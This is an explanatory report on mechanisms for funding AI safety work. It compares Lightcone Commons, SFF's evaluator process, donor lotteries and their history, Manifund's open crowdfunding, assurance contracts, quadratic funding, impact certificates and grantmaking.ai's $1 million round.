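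Lightspeed Grants never ran a second round, largely because nobody paid for its staff. It gave its five evaluators $20,000 each, and Habryka estimated that the round took about eight months of his team's time, much of it his own. He thought he would need about $500,000 a year to continue. Coefficient told him it would fund only his team's work on LessWrong. A lawsuit from the bankrupt FTX also made it hard for the team to hand out millions of dollars.

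Giving away $9.62 million cost $500,000, or about 5% of the amount given, which is not high. But donors in a shared round want their money to reach projects, and each can hope that another will pay for the software and staff. So donor chicken can affect the platform itself as well as its projects.

### How Lightcone Commons differs

Lightcone Commons deals with this by charging funders a 5% fee on top of their grants, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose recommendations they follow. Large funders get a discount. At launch, Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. On $20 million, the platform's share would be $600,000 before discounts, more than the $500,000 a year that Lightspeed Grants had lacked. The estimate for the first round later rose to about $45 million. In November, Lightcone Commons announced on its website that it had decided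 its first round of grants and posted a report on what it funded.

An evaluator paid 2% of the money they direct earns $100,000 for directing $5 million, five times the flat fee that Lightspeed Grants paid. This could attract busy people who would never take a job at a foundation. Percentage pay also rewards evaluators for winning funders' trust, which they might do with good judgment or merely with persuasive writing. Funders can protect themselves by comparing several evaluators, although that takes time.

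Habryka estimates that a funder needs two or three hours to take part if they bring an evaluator they trust, about ten if they want to choose among the platform's evaluators, and about 50 if they want to pick projects directly. For someone giving away a few hundred thousand dollars, even 50 hours is far less work than setting up a foundation. Habryka advises funders who still aren't sure whom to trust after putting in the time to give less.

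No funder or evaluator can veto another's grant. Habryka wants people with opposing worldviews to share costs where they agree and criticize each other where they don't. Funders can send money through the platform's nonprofit, though Habryka keeps the right to refuse particular grants sent that way. A funder who disagrees with a refusal can still pay the project directly.

The platform also has its own version of speculation grants, made by direct grantors, who get a budget from a funder to spend between rounds. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round allocates the project $40,000, the project receives another $30,000 and the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. Habryka encourages funders to enlarge the budgets of direct grantors whose grants turn out very well, and to refund part of any grant that the round almost supported. Direct grantors can therefore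 guarantee a promising project some money in case the round rejects it, at a limited cost to their budgets. Habryka kept the program small in the first round, but hopes that most successful applicants will eventually get some money this way.

The main attraction for applicants is that one application can reach many funders. The form has four required sections, and applicants can edit it after submitting. The platform also imported recent applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and other funds can collect applications through it. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, anyone who applies to that fund, which the nonprofit Ought sponsors, also enters the standard round.

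The evaluators are less varied than the open design allows. Funders can bring anyone they like, but Habryka personally selects the rest. Of the seven people he had confirmed for the first round, himself included, four were also on SFF's public list of speculation budget holders: Habryka, Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A project these four dislike has a poor chance on both platforms, so applicants rejected by SFF gain less from a second platform than they might expect from the number of funders. Habryka has said he is trying to recruit others, including a former program director at Coefficient and the head of a safety team at Google DeepMind.

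### Complaints from SFF's evaluators

Habryka's redesign came as SFF's process was under strain. In the summer of 2026, one of the six evaluators in its main track, who goes by Zach, published *SFF is very suboptimal*. He liked the basic idea of evaluators competing to convince funders, because no funder has to hand over much power, but he criticized how SFF carried it out. He guessed that SFF's grants would achieve more than half as much as a better system could with the same budget. He based this on past rounds and on how the process worked, since the funders had not yet decided on that year's grants.

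SFF had told evaluators to expect about 30 hours of work, but Zach found that the required tasks alone took much longer. One task was to glance at and score 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or about 20 seconds each. The applications were so long that he thought he had read none of them in full, and he and others often relied on AI summaries. He wrote that the software was full of bugs and sometimes deleted his work.

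Ethan, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that operates SFF's rounds, confirmed the lost work in the comments. He checked the edit log and found that the software had reversed one of Zach's notes and cut off three others. He said evaluators had to skim about 200 proposals, up from 120 the year before, but form opinions on only 50. The rest of the workload had not changed. Even so, 50 proposals in 30 hours leaves 36 minutes for each, before subtracting time for skimming, meetings or discussion.

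They also disagreed about the application form. Zach thought its length wasted applicants' time and kept good projects away. Ethan replied that a shorter form would bring in more careless applications, which would compete for attention with serious ones. He also corrected some of Zach's other claims, pointing out that SFF does interview its users and that its software has tools for dividing up the proposals.

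Even perfect software would not fix the more serious problems Zach raised. Several evaluators had little experience of grantmaking, and he thought some of their curves did not match their opinions. One experienced evaluator initially drew curves on which no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, then raised the limit for some applicants after Zach objected. An evaluator from the round who thought Zach might be describing them said the limit made more sense in context but endorsed the rest of the post. The limit was not absurd by past standards, since SFF's published list for 2025 has only one recommendation above $1.7 million. But an evaluator who sets the limit too low also undervalues the dollars below it, and other people may not notice.

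Evaluators also change from year to year, so nobody follows an organization over time. They often don't know what professional grantmakers know about an applicant, including whether another funder is about to support it. Zach thought SFF's evaluators paid too little attention to Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. In many cases, he wrote, Good Ventures is happy to cover an organization's whole budget and would prefer that other donors support projects it cannot. The S-process divides costs fairly among participating funders, but it cannot do so with a large funder who doesn't take part. Moskovitz is among the funders of Lightcone Commons' first round, but Coefficient still directs most of his giving through its own process.

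Mowshowitz took part in the same round, his fourth, and thought Zach's specific complaints were valid. He had often spent more than 30 hours on a round, sometimes several times that. He felt the process was clearly breaking down, because he had over 200 applications to remember even after the speculation grants had filtered out many others. He was still positive overall, because SFF had better software, more money and much stronger applicants than in earlier years. He would have been glad to see his choices receive far more money than the round had to give.

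Three evaluators, including one who likes the process, agree that the workload was too heavy. But two of them are not neutral about the remedy. Zach hoped that Habryka's new system would replace SFF's, and Mowshowitz earns a share of the money he directs through the new system.

Lightcone Commons drops several of the duties they complained about. Evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look at every application, and they can keep to subjects they know. They also update one list from round to round instead of starting again, so someone who stays for years can get to know the applicants. Habryka still expects newcomers to spend 40 to 50 hours at the start and then 20 to 30 hours each quarter. That comes to at least 120 hours over a year with four rounds, far more than SFF asks for its annual round.

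The lighter rules put unknown applicants at a disadvantage. SFF has traditionally assigned at least one evaluator to investigate every application in a round, but on Lightcone Commons, evaluators may not investigate an application at all. Habryka's staff read each one as it arrives and rate it from one to five stars, and evaluators with little time will be tempted to start with the highest rated. A reader of the launch announcement asked how much the staff's own preferences would influence where the money goes. If evaluators rely heavily on the ratings, a few Lightcone employees will do much of the choosing, as a foundation's staff would.

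## The case for donor lotteries

Someone with $10,000 to give is too small a donor for Lightcone Commons. They have as much trouble as larger donors telling good projects from bad ones, but far less money to justify the effort of evaluating them. A donor lottery is meant for such donors.

### The arithmetic

A donor who puts c dollars into a pot of P dollars wins with probability c/P, so the amount each donor directs, averaged over many draws, is

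c/P × P = c

On average, a donor directs the same amount of money through a lottery as by giving alone, but spends less time deciding where it goes. Suppose ten people have $10,000 each, and choosing well takes 50 hours. If they act separately, they spend 500 hours in total. If they hold a lottery, only the winner needs to spend 50 hours, deciding where to give $100,000. Each entrant therefore spends five hours on average.

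In practice, few people would spend 50 hours on a $10,000 gift. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who won the first lottery after putting in about $5,000, wrote in *Donor Lottery Debrief* (2020) that he would otherwise have spent a couple of hours choosing among organizations he already knew. Ten donors like him would spend 20 hours in total. If one winner spends 50 hours instead, the research behind the money more than doubles. The lottery helps such donors by improving their choices, not by saving them time. A larger sum also allows new kinds of grants, such as a small group's first salary.

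Entrants don't need to approve of each other's choices. In the ten-person lottery, you have a 90% chance of someone else deciding where your $10,000 goes, and a 10% chance of deciding where the other nine people's $90,000 goes. Both work out to $9,000, so on average you lose nothing even if the others would waste the money. The exception is when an entrant would do harm and could do more harm per dollar with a large sum.

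The argument depends on the last dollar of the pot doing about as much good as the first. If you want to support one small project that can use only $60,000, a one-in-ten chance of giving it $100,000 provides $6,000 of useful funding on average, compared with $10,000 from an ordinary gift. A winner can avoid this problem by dividing the pot among several projects. The problem is very small for AI safety as a whole, because $100,000 is about 1/18,500 of what funders expected to give in 2026.

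Someone also has to research where to give the winnings. Giving What We Can, the last organization to run the lotteries, recommended entering only if you, or someone you trust, would commit time to the decision. Lotteries also suit only donors who care more about results than about choosing projects themselves, because most entrants never pick one. They miss the practice, the contact with grantees and the pleasure of supporting something they like, though they can keep some of this by giving part of their budget directly.

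### Seventeen draws

Shulman's *Creating donor advised fund lottery* (2016) described two versions of the idea. In one, a small donor gives to a large donor's charity in exchange for a 1-in-100 chance that the large donor will give $100,000 to the small donor's charity. In the other, a group pools its donations and each dollar buys one ticket. Shulman suspected the practice would spread only if an institution made it very easy to take part.

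The first draw took place on January 15, 2017. According to Christiano's *Donor lottery details* (2017), 18 people contributed a total of $45,650, and Christiano promised to grant that amount from his own donor-advised fund as the winner wished. He divided the numbers from zero to about 1.1 trillion among the entrants in proportion to their contributions. A public random-number service run by the U.S. government supplied the winning number, about 55.7 billion. Telleen-Lawton won with a $5,050 contribution, which covered every number up to about 122 billion and gave an 11% chance of winning. Organizing the lottery took Christiano three or four hours.

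Shulman and Christiano then asked the Centre for Effective Altruism to take over (SamDeere, 2017, *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery*). The Centre ran the draws through EA Funds, its group of pooled charitable funds, and Giving What We Can ran them from the 2022 round onward.

These later lotteries fixed the size of the pot in advance. A wealthy donor, called the backstop or benefactor, made up whatever the entrants didn't contribute and held tickets for that share. *Announcing the 2019-20 Donor Lottery* (SamDeere, 2019) named Shulman as the backstop for that round, with discretionary funds he held at the Centre. If the backstop's tickets won, the organizers kept the money for future pots.

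Giving What We Can's entry list for a $500,000 lottery in January 2019 shows that entrants contributed $168,913 and the backstop covered the other $331,087. The backstop had a 34% chance of losing $331,087 and a 66% chance of gaining $168,913. The expected loss and expected gain are both about $112,000, so a backstop loses nothing on average but must accept large swings. Its backing lets entrants know their odds from the start and compete for a much bigger pot than they could fill themselves.

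The table's data on pots after 2017 come from Giving What We Can. Its data on winners come mainly from the organizers' announcements, including *The 2021 EA Funds Donor Lottery is now open* (2021) and Kuhn, Giving What We Can and Baka's *The 2022 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (2022). Some donors entered more than once, so there can be slightly fewer donors than entries.

| Draw (January) | Pot | Entries | Winner | Reported grants, by cause |
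|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $45,650 | 18 | Timothy Telleen-Lawton | Community building, $25,000; pandemic forecasting, $23,500 |
| 2018 | $100,000 | not listed | Adam Gleave | Several groups, including one working on food supply after disasters |
| 2019 | $500,000 | 22 | Anonymous | Alternatives to meat, $165,000; Covid-19 response |
| 2019 | $100,000 | not listed | Backstop | none |
| 2020 | $500,000 | not listed | Elizabeth Barnes | no report |
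| 2020 | $100,000 | not listed | Echo Nolan | no report |
| 2021 | $500,000, $100,000 and $20,000 | not listed | not listed | no report |
| 2022 | $2 million | not listed | Anonymous | no report |
| 2022 | $500,000 | not listed | Lorenzo Buonanno | no report |
| 2022 | $100,000 | 19 | Backstop | none |
| 2023 | $2 million, $500,000 and $100,000 | not listed | Backstop, all three | none |
| 2024 | $100,000 | not listed | not listed | no report |
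| 2025 | $200,000 | 21 | Anonymous | not listed |

The 16 pots since 2018 total $7.42 million, but the backstop won at least $2.8 million. Giving What We Can's *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) reported $4.7 million in winnings, which is close to the remaining $4.62 million, so entrants probably won nearly all the other pots, including those with no winner in the table.

The pots shrank after 2023 because the backstop donor stopped taking part. Giving What We Can wrote in a comment under *The 2023 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (2023) that the donor's reasons were unrelated to the lottery. In the last round, 21 donors put $108,578 toward a $200,000 pot, which gave them a combined 54% chance of winning.

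That draw, on January 29, 2025, appears to be the most recent. In April, Giving What We Can dropped the lottery and nine other projects to focus on persuading people to pledge part of their income to charity. It offered its software and advice to any successor, and had started talks with EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism about taking it over. Neither seems to have held a lottery since, so donors who wanted to enter one in late 2026 would probably have to organize it themselves.

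### What the winners did

Telleen-Lawton took more than three years to give away his winnings. He met the leaders of the Czech Association for Effective Altruism while teaching at workshops they hosted near Prague in October 2017. The group depended on volunteers and was about to become less effective because its director had left for a paid job. He decided to pay for one full-time position for a year. He sent $25,000, about $5,000 more than he had planned, because the organization handling the transfer charged a fee of 8% on smaller amounts and 5% on larger ones.

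He believed the group would otherwise have needed at least eight more months to hire staff. He based this estimate on conversations with one of the group's leaders, who had an obvious reason to value the grant. The group later helped run a summer school and a research program on AI safety, which is the clearest link between any reported lottery grant and the field.

The other $23,500 went to Epidemic Forecasting, a project that a colleague told him about in April 2020. It was deciding how many forecasters and engineers to hire, and he thought the usual funders might take much longer to commit. In *Donor Lottery Debrief*, he wrote that neither recipient had known he was looking for projects, and that not advertising this was probably his biggest mistake. He also thought he had lost at least $5,000 by investing the money badly before donating it.

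The winner of the $500,000 pot in 2019, a trader living in Hong Kong, first expected to support work on the long-term future or on the effective altruism movement. According to *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1* (2020), the winner found that large donors already knew the main organizations working on the long-term future, and expected donors who had made money in cryptocurrency to give more. Organizations serving the movement were hard to judge from Hong Kong, far from the communities around San Francisco and London.

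The winner therefore turned to animal welfare and gave $165,000 to the European and Asian branches of the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. The institute was already popular with donors in that field, but the winner thought they undervalued its efforts to make the alternatives cheaper and tastier because they overestimated how many people moral arguments about animals would persuade. The winner also lived in Hong Kong, which made it easier to examine the Asian branch. *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 2* (2020) describes a second set of grants, which went to neglected responses to Covid-19. Nearly two years after the draw, the winner had not seriously begun planning the next set.

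Neither winner recorded how many hours they spent, so nobody can check the 50 hours in the example against these cases. The winners did do research that a $5,000 or $30,000 donor would be unlikely to do. But there were also long delays, and one winner looked at the field closest to AI safety and decided that others could fund it better.

Gleave (2018) wrote *2017 donor lottery report* mainly for other donors, since several of the groups he chose still needed money. According to *Donor Lotteries Aren't Worth the Effort* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2025), no winner since the 2019 draw had published a report by February 2025. The public evidence therefore covers $645,650 of pots, and there is no published account of what the two largest prizes since that draw paid for.

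### Objections and replies

That anonymous critic mainly objects that a lottery leaves a random person to evaluate projects. A fund can choose managers for their skill and keep them long enough to improve. The critic would be surprised if a random entrant could beat an EA Funds manager after 40 hours of research. About 500 hours might be enough, but that is a lot of work for a pot of $100,000 to $200,000. If the winner's time is worth $100 an hour, that work costs $50,000, so the winner's choices on a $150,000 pot would have to do a third more good than the fund's to break even.

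Neel Nanda, the Manifund regrantor, replied that a winner can give the pot to a fund. If he had ten times as much money, he could make each of his usual donations ten times larger and do about ten times as much good. He would therefore happily take a 10% chance of that, since he could skip the work of choosing where to donate the other 90% of the time, and any extra research would be a bonus.

This is a good answer for people who would otherwise choose projects themselves. Someone who already gives to a fund spends almost no time choosing, so a lottery only gives them the option of doing better if they win. The critic also worried that winners would overrate their judgment, and found no evidence that any winner had given the money to a fund. The 2019 winner considered doing so and reviewed the LTFF's recent grants, but found them about as hard to assess as the projects.

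Extra research may not change a donor's mind, either. *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries* (2022) was written by a donor who had once earned enough to give away as much as a lottery winner would. He spent little time on the decision, that time didn't change his views, and he gave to the places he would have chosen with less money. He thought lotteries had made more sense in 2016, when far fewer people worked full time on choosing grants. By contrast, having more money made Telleen-Lawton look beyond the organizations he already knew. It is unclear which experience is more typical.

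A commenter on *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* (2020) raised another concern, that one winner might choose worse than the donors would separately. Ten people know about more projects than one does, and their mistakes partly cancel out. Over many draws, each person's preferences get their fair share of the money, but a single draw can send all of it to one person's favorite cause. The winner can reduce this problem by asking the other entrants for suggestions, but doesn't have to, and an anonymous winner may prefer not to.

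Requiring winners to publish a report would let other people benefit from their research, but could discourage people from entering. *Should donor lottery winners write reports?* models this tradeoff and provisionally favors reports, though its author became unsure after a commenter pointed out that readers might trust a winner's judgment too much. Another commenter, Larks, argued that the lottery is useful even if the winner publishes nothing, because more research goes into each dollar donated.

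The law limits what winners can do. They receive no money and can only recommend grants, and the charity running the lottery makes the final decision. This arrangement let entrants in the United States and Britain deduct their contributions from tax, but it rules out some uses of the money, such as political donations. SamDeere warned that the Centre for Effective Altruism was likely to be somewhat averse to riskier grants, and offered American and British winners a donor-advised fund as an alternative. However, such a fund is a poor way to pay independent researchers.

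How gambling law applies is less clear. A commenter on *Donor lotteries demonstration and FAQ* (2016) mentioned "possible legal complications" if an existing charity ran a donor lottery, but didn't name a specific law. Charities later held 16 draws, so they could evidently manage the obstacles, but Giving What We Can told potential successors that they would need their own legal and financial framework.

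Finally, a lottery only changes who directs donations that people have already decided to make. It doesn't raise money by itself, and much of each pot came from a backstop who was already a donor. Demand has been modest even among people who like the idea. Ben Kuhn, a donor, considered entering in 2017 but decided against it because the pot was so small compared with his contribution that he would have had about a 50% chance of winning and having to choose where to give anyway. A larger pot would have solved this problem, but it would have needed more entrants or a bigger backstop.

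## The case for open crowdfunding and public listings

Unlike most people who enter a donor lottery, every donor on a crowdfunding site chooses which projects to fund, and nobody has to appoint them first. Supporters think anyone should be able to post a project or fund one. People who have taken a course or used a piece of software often know more about it than a grantmaker does. Manifund suspects that this knowledge gets lost when a few funders make most of the decisions.

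### How the listings work

Manifund began taking public proposals from anyone in 2023. According to its review of that year, it received 150 proposals, and about 40 individual donors gave them a total of $95,000. That is an average of about $2,400 per donor, so the money came from a small group of fairly generous people.

The proposals vary widely. Manifund has listed a European program to give independent safety researchers shared access to advanced AI models, a survey of what makes the public trust AI rules, and one person's fees for an AI engineering course.

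Each organizer sets a funding minimum of at least $500, and offers stay pending until they total that amount. Suppose a researcher needs $30,000 to leave a job and start a project. If the minimum is set at that amount, the researcher gets either enough to quit or nothing, and no donor pays for a project that can't begin.

Anyone can comment on a proposal, and applicants can answer questions in public. Comments sometimes reveal problems that the staff missed. By August 2024, concerns from outsiders had led Manifund to pause two of about 160 grants.

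A public proposal can also reach people the applicant never contacted. Neuronpedia, a tool for studying the inner workings of AI models, began as a $2,500 proposal. Regrantors noticed the proposal, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use the tool, according to Manifund. A potential funder contacted MATS after seeing its listing.

These are Manifund's favorite examples, and regrantors rather than the public discovered Neuronpedia. Chen spent half of his 2023 regranting budget on projects from the open listings, but Manifund found that regrantors generally preferred projects they had started themselves. Screening was also a constant burden for the staff because many proposals did not look useful or did not suit the site. Manifund rated its open call 6 out of 10.

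Projects that are easy to get excited about have an advantage with the public. Two examples come from outside AI safety. Lantern Bioworks, a company that wanted to prevent cavities with modified bacteria, reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News and raised $40,600 from eight donors and two regrantors. A plan for anti-mosquito drones spread widely on Twitter and drew many small donations.

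MATS raised much more, $190,000, but $150,000 of it came from one regrantor, Tristan Hume of Anthropic. The rest came from only six other donors and one other regrantor. A study of how people respond to different descriptions of effective altruism raised $26,800 from three donors and two regrantors.

### Free riders and refund bonuses

If AI becomes safer, people who never donated benefit too, so each donor is tempted to let others pay. Habryka calls this standoff "donor chicken". On a public site, though, donors are mostly strangers, and nobody can broker a deal between them. A minimum funding threshold protects donors from paying for a project that is only partly funded, but they can still gain by waiting for others to give.

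A dominant assurance contract tries to remove that temptation by paying donors a bonus if the appeal fails. Suppose a project costs $10,000, and ten donors would each be willing to pay up to $1,500 to make it happen. The organizer asks each of them for $1,000. If anyone refuses, everyone who pledged gets a full refund and another $50. One donor's choice then looks like this:

| | The other nine all pledge | At least one of the others refuses |
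|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Pays $1,000 for a project worth $1,500 to the donor: gains $500 | Gets a refund and the bonus: gains $50 |
| Refuse | The project fails: gains $0 | The project fails: gains $0 |

Pledging is better whatever the others do. If all ten see this, the project goes ahead and the organizer pays no bonus. If one refuses, the organizer owes the other nine a total of $450.

The argument is this simple only because the project needs all ten donors. If 200 people like a project that needs only 100 of them, each can again hope that enough others will pay. The bonus still encourages people to support an appeal that looks likely to fail, but someone has to fund the bonus, and people who don't care about the project might pledge just to collect it.

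At the end of 2023, Manifund described these contracts as a partial solution that it wanted to try. It now lists them among its past experiments, without giving results there. The case for using them in AI safety therefore rests mainly on theory.

### Quadratic funding

Another way to encourage small donors is to match their gifts. With ordinary matching, a $1,000 gift attracts ten times as much as a $100 gift. Quadratic funding gives more weight to the number of donors. To score a project, the software adds the square roots of its gifts and squares the total. It then divides the matching money among projects in proportion to their scores.

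Say three projects each raise $100, and a wealthy donor provides $3,000 in matching money:

| Project | Gifts | Sum of square roots | Score | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 1 of $100 | 10 | 100 | $100 |
| Course | 4 of $25 | 20 | 400 | $400 |
| Newsletter | 25 of $4 | 50 | 2,500 | $2,500 |

The newsletter gets 25 times as much as the lab because it has 25 times as many donors. A donor who quadruples a gift only doubles its square root, so one rich person can't easily dominate the result.

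Manifund tried this in August 2024 with a round called EA Community Choice, for projects that had helped people in the effective altruism movement. An anonymous donor provided $200,000, half for participants to give away and half for matching donations. Anyone could claim $100 to direct to projects, plus up to $700 more for ties to the movement, such as organizing a local group or working at one of its organizations. People could also donate their own money and have it matched. The $100,000 for participants was enough for between 125 and 1,000 people, depending on how much each claimed, and one latecomer wrote that it ran out within hours.

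Some of the resulting payments were tiny. Manifund's *EA Community Choice* page shows a match of $2,566 for 80,000 Hours, $735 for an open-source forecasting project and $96 for a project to test messages about the risk of an AI catastrophe. The round covered community projects of every kind, so its results are weak evidence of how the method would work for AI safety research. Manifund invited donors to fund a similar round for technical AI safety.

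80,000 Hours received about 27 times as much as the messaging project, although the field's largest funder already backed it. Manifund had suggested that participants reward projects for value already received. This is a reasonable way to judge a careers service or a local group, whose users know whether it helped them. Popularity is a poorer guide to the value of research meant to prevent a future disaster, because such research may have no users yet.

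A fixed pool of matching money can encourage donors to favor projects that are already popular. One commenter imagined three donors with $1 each and $3 in matching money. One donor gives to project B, another gives to project C, and the third likes projects A and B equally. If the third donor splits the dollar between A and B, those two projects together receive about $2.32 of the match. If the whole dollar goes to B, they receive $2.40. The third donor therefore gets more matching money for the projects they like by ignoring A, because B already has a supporter. Another commenter replied that the effect is small when each project receives only a small share of the pool.

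Collusion is a bigger risk. In the table above, the lab's only donor could open 25 accounts and give $4 from each, which would raise the lab's score from 100 to 2,500. Two organizers could also trade support. If each has $100 and gives it all to their own project, both projects score 100, but if they each split the money evenly between the two projects, both score 200.

Chen was not very worried, because he generally trusted people in the community and nobody could withdraw the money for themselves. At worst, someone could direct more than their fair share. Manifund monitored new accounts, made all donations public and reserved the right to change the rules if people exploited them. For larger rounds, Chen suggested asking participants for $10 of their own money, which they would lose if they lied about their qualifications.

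These precautions seem adequate for $100,000 but might not stop people from cheating for a much larger prize. They also do little about traded support, which can look like ordinary friendliness. One commenter asked Manifund to set clear rules because many people would not realize that such trades distort the result. Another had assumed the trades were basically fine.

The round encouraged people to look closely at small projects. One participant spent a couple of evenings with his partner deciding where to give $600, and they published their notes on most of the projects in *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*. No foundation could afford to pay for that much attention per dollar, but other donors can use the notes for free.

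### Impact certificates

An impact certificate offers early supporters a possible profit. Investors fund a project at the start and receive shares in the credit for its results. If the project succeeds, a later funder may buy those shares. The later funder can see the results before paying, and investors have a reason to look for good projects and help them.

Manifund gives the example of a team that needs $5,000 for a forecasting model. An investor named Ivan pays $3,000 at a valuation of $6,000, so he owns half of the certificates. Other investors provide the rest. The model later helps hospitals prepare for a pandemic, and a foundation decides the work was worth $18,000. It buys Ivan's half for $9,000, giving him a profit of $6,000. On Manifund, he can only donate that profit to charity.

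Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), held the first round with Manifund in 2023. He promised at least $20,000 to buy certificates from forecasting projects, and investors funded 18 projects. About six months later, five judges estimated what each project was worth. In *Impact market mini grants results*, Alexander reported that some projects collapsed and their investors lost their whole investment, while others became far more valuable than investors expected. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* puts the final payments at $31,000. Manifund was pleased that the system worked, but thought the projects were probably slightly worse than those in Alexander's earlier round of ordinary grants.

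An attempt to use certificates for work on AI went badly. Coefficient was offering $225,000 in prizes for essays about AI. Manifund invited the writers to sell shares in their possible winnings, but only five essays were included and none won.

The largest test was ACX Grants 2024. Alexander and his judges gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects, and rejected applicants could offer certificates instead. Five funders, including SFF and the LTFF, agreed to consider buying them in 2025. They would value each completed project like a new proposal that was certain to succeed.

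Investors put only about $50,000 into 12 projects, at a combined valuation of about $200,000. Manifund thought adverse selection was part of the problem, since Alexander had already funded most of the obviously good projects. Investors also found it hard to predict what five funders with broad goals would pay, and both they and project organizers found the auction confusing.

Manifund learned something similar from a smaller round that paid $16,000 to 12 projects for users of the prediction-market site Manifold. The best projects had received no money from investors at the start, so an ordinary prize would have worked just as well. By the spring of 2024 Manifund was less enthusiastic about certificates, because it had not found a case where they improved funding decisions. Certificates require a project, an investor and a later buyer to agree to an unfamiliar arrangement, and the investor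 has to worry that the project will fail or the buyer will change its mind.

The volunteer budgets were a more successful part of the 2024 round. When few investors appeared, Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest in the certificates. Anton Makiievskyi, a donor, paid for all the budgets and added $5,000 to one volunteer's after reading his thoughtful comments. The volunteers helped direct about $17,000 and gave applicants detailed feedback. However, most projects needed more than $500, so volunteers had to coordinate, which Manifund thought they could have done much better. Some volunteers also disliked being asked to seek a profit.

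### grantmaking.ai's $1 million round

In the summer of 2026, Makiievskyi funded a much larger experiment, this time with ordinary grants. He brought together the team behind grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety projects that need money, and provided $1 million for its first round. The site's announcement, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, reserved $100,000 of this as grantmaking budgets for the people who wrote the best comments on applications.

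The team wanted to fund projects that were too small for large funders to evaluate efficiently. Applicants could ask for $5,000 to $50,000. They did not need a legal entity because Manifund handled the payments, and they could copy an existing Manifund proposal into the form with one click. They had to report any other funding they received during the round, which helps prevent two funders from paying for the same work. Successful applicants also agreed to publish a short update every quarter.

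The team first planned to make all applications and reviews public. By the time the round opened, it had decided to let applicants hide some sensitive details and to let reviewers leave private comments that other funders could ask to see. This probably makes the reviews more candid, but it leaves ordinary donors with less information than the funders have.

Three reviewers assessed the applications: Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the research firm Arb; Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS; and Abramovitch, who runs the Falcon Fund. All three were already regrantors, according to Manifund.

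The round attracted 581 applications and funded 33 of them, just under 6%, with a mean grant of $30,303. ACX Grants had a similar success rate the year before, funding 42 of 654 applicants, according to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Alexander, 2025). Alexander said his team turned down some good ideas because it couldn't evaluate them in enough depth. The reviewers at grantmaking.ai had the same difficulty. Spending ten minutes on each application would take one person about 97 hours, and the team aimed to finish 15 days after its priority deadline.

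Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* page, a public ledger of the round, shows 26 of the grants partway through the payments. They range from $10,000 to $50,000 and total $797,450, with seven at the maximum. Many of the projects would be unusual for a large foundation:

| Project | Grant |
|---|---|
| Software to help DNA suppliers screen their customers | $50,000 |
| Salaries for an AI safety group in Argentina | $27,000 |
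| A student program at a group that campaigns for AI safeguards | $25,000 |
| Requests for European governments' records on AI risks | $20,000 |
| A library of computer-checked theorems about AI safety | $15,000 |

The ledger lists six grants, worth $223,000, as made on Leech's recommendation. One reviewer's enthusiasm was apparently enough to get a project funded, as it is in the S-process. Anyone could post a project or comment on one, but experienced regrantors chose most of the grants.

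The budgets for commenters open up the decisions further by letting people without a reputation in the field show good judgment before anyone trusts them with money. The main danger is that commenters will copy the reviewers' opinions to look wise, or write a lot to get noticed. A funder could guard against this by checking whether a commenter spotted good projects before others did.

If the first round went well, the team hoped to give away about $1 million a month. At the same rate, that would mean nearly 7,000 applications and about 400 grants a year. Three reviewers with other jobs could not read that many proposals carefully, so the plan depends on finding commenters who can share the work.

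## Do part-time deciders choose as well as full-time grantmakers?

Regrantors, SFF's evaluators and grantmaking.ai's reviewers nearly all have other jobs. Some people think choosing grants should be a job in itself. An anonymous donor whose gifts have run into the millions, regrantorfan, in *A Donor’s Biggest Decision*, compares people who pick their own charities to hobbyists explaining heart surgery to a surgeon. (The "regrantors" this donor recommends are professionally run funds, not individuals with budgets like Manifund's.)

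The donor's main reason is that donors get little feedback. Bad drivers crash and bad entrepreneurs run out of money, but bad donors may never learn that they chose badly. The donor therefore thinks donors should rely on people who have time to check what they fund. The donor allows for exceptions, since some of their own best gifts were personal choices made after years of learning about a field. They also find it harder to choose between AI safety funds than between global health funds, because AI safety has fewer funds, which disagree more and whose results are harder to assess.

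That last point weakens the comparison with surgery. Surgeons improve by seeing which patients recover. A full-time AI safety grantmaker learns more about applicants than a part-timer does, but both get few clear results to learn from.

### What full-time grantmakers can do

*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* (Stein-Perlman, 2026) listed the advantages of a foundation over a shared round. Stein-Perlman is the SFF evaluator Zach, whose complaints about that process came later. A foundation can make one employee responsible for following each organization, and that employee can keep sensitive information private. It can also steer a grantee by making money conditional on what the group does or avoids. An SFF evaluator can tell a group what they would like it to do, but the group has little reason to listen because it doesn't know how much money that evaluator will direct next year.

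A commenter defending SFF replied that, of its six to twelve evaluators, three to six usually return from the year before, and that its paid staff and speculation budget holders also carry knowledge forward. Habryka thinks a shared round could eventually build better institutional knowledge than Coefficient has, though he concedes this is unproven. He also considers it a weakness of foundations that their employees share a reputation and so have reason to present a united front to the donor, whereas competing evaluators criticize each other's choices.

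Another commenter pointed out that a foundation can decide a project should exist and then look for people to run it. Someone doing this work for a few months alongside another job can't promise those people money. Regrantors can, because they already have a budget, but it is often too small. Becker wrote in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that nobody told him which talented person should start which organization, perhaps because a share of his $50,000 would not have paid for a new organization.

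Finding or creating projects may matter far more than ranking applications well. Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, compares two grantmakers. One finds a new project that does ten times as much good per dollar as the alternatives and moves $1 million to it, which adds the equivalent of $9 million. The other makes the right decision about a $1 million project that is 1.5 times as good as the alternatives, which adds only $500,000. If he is right, part-time deciders don't need to match professionals' judgment of ordinary proposals, as long as they find a few outstanding projects that professionals miss.

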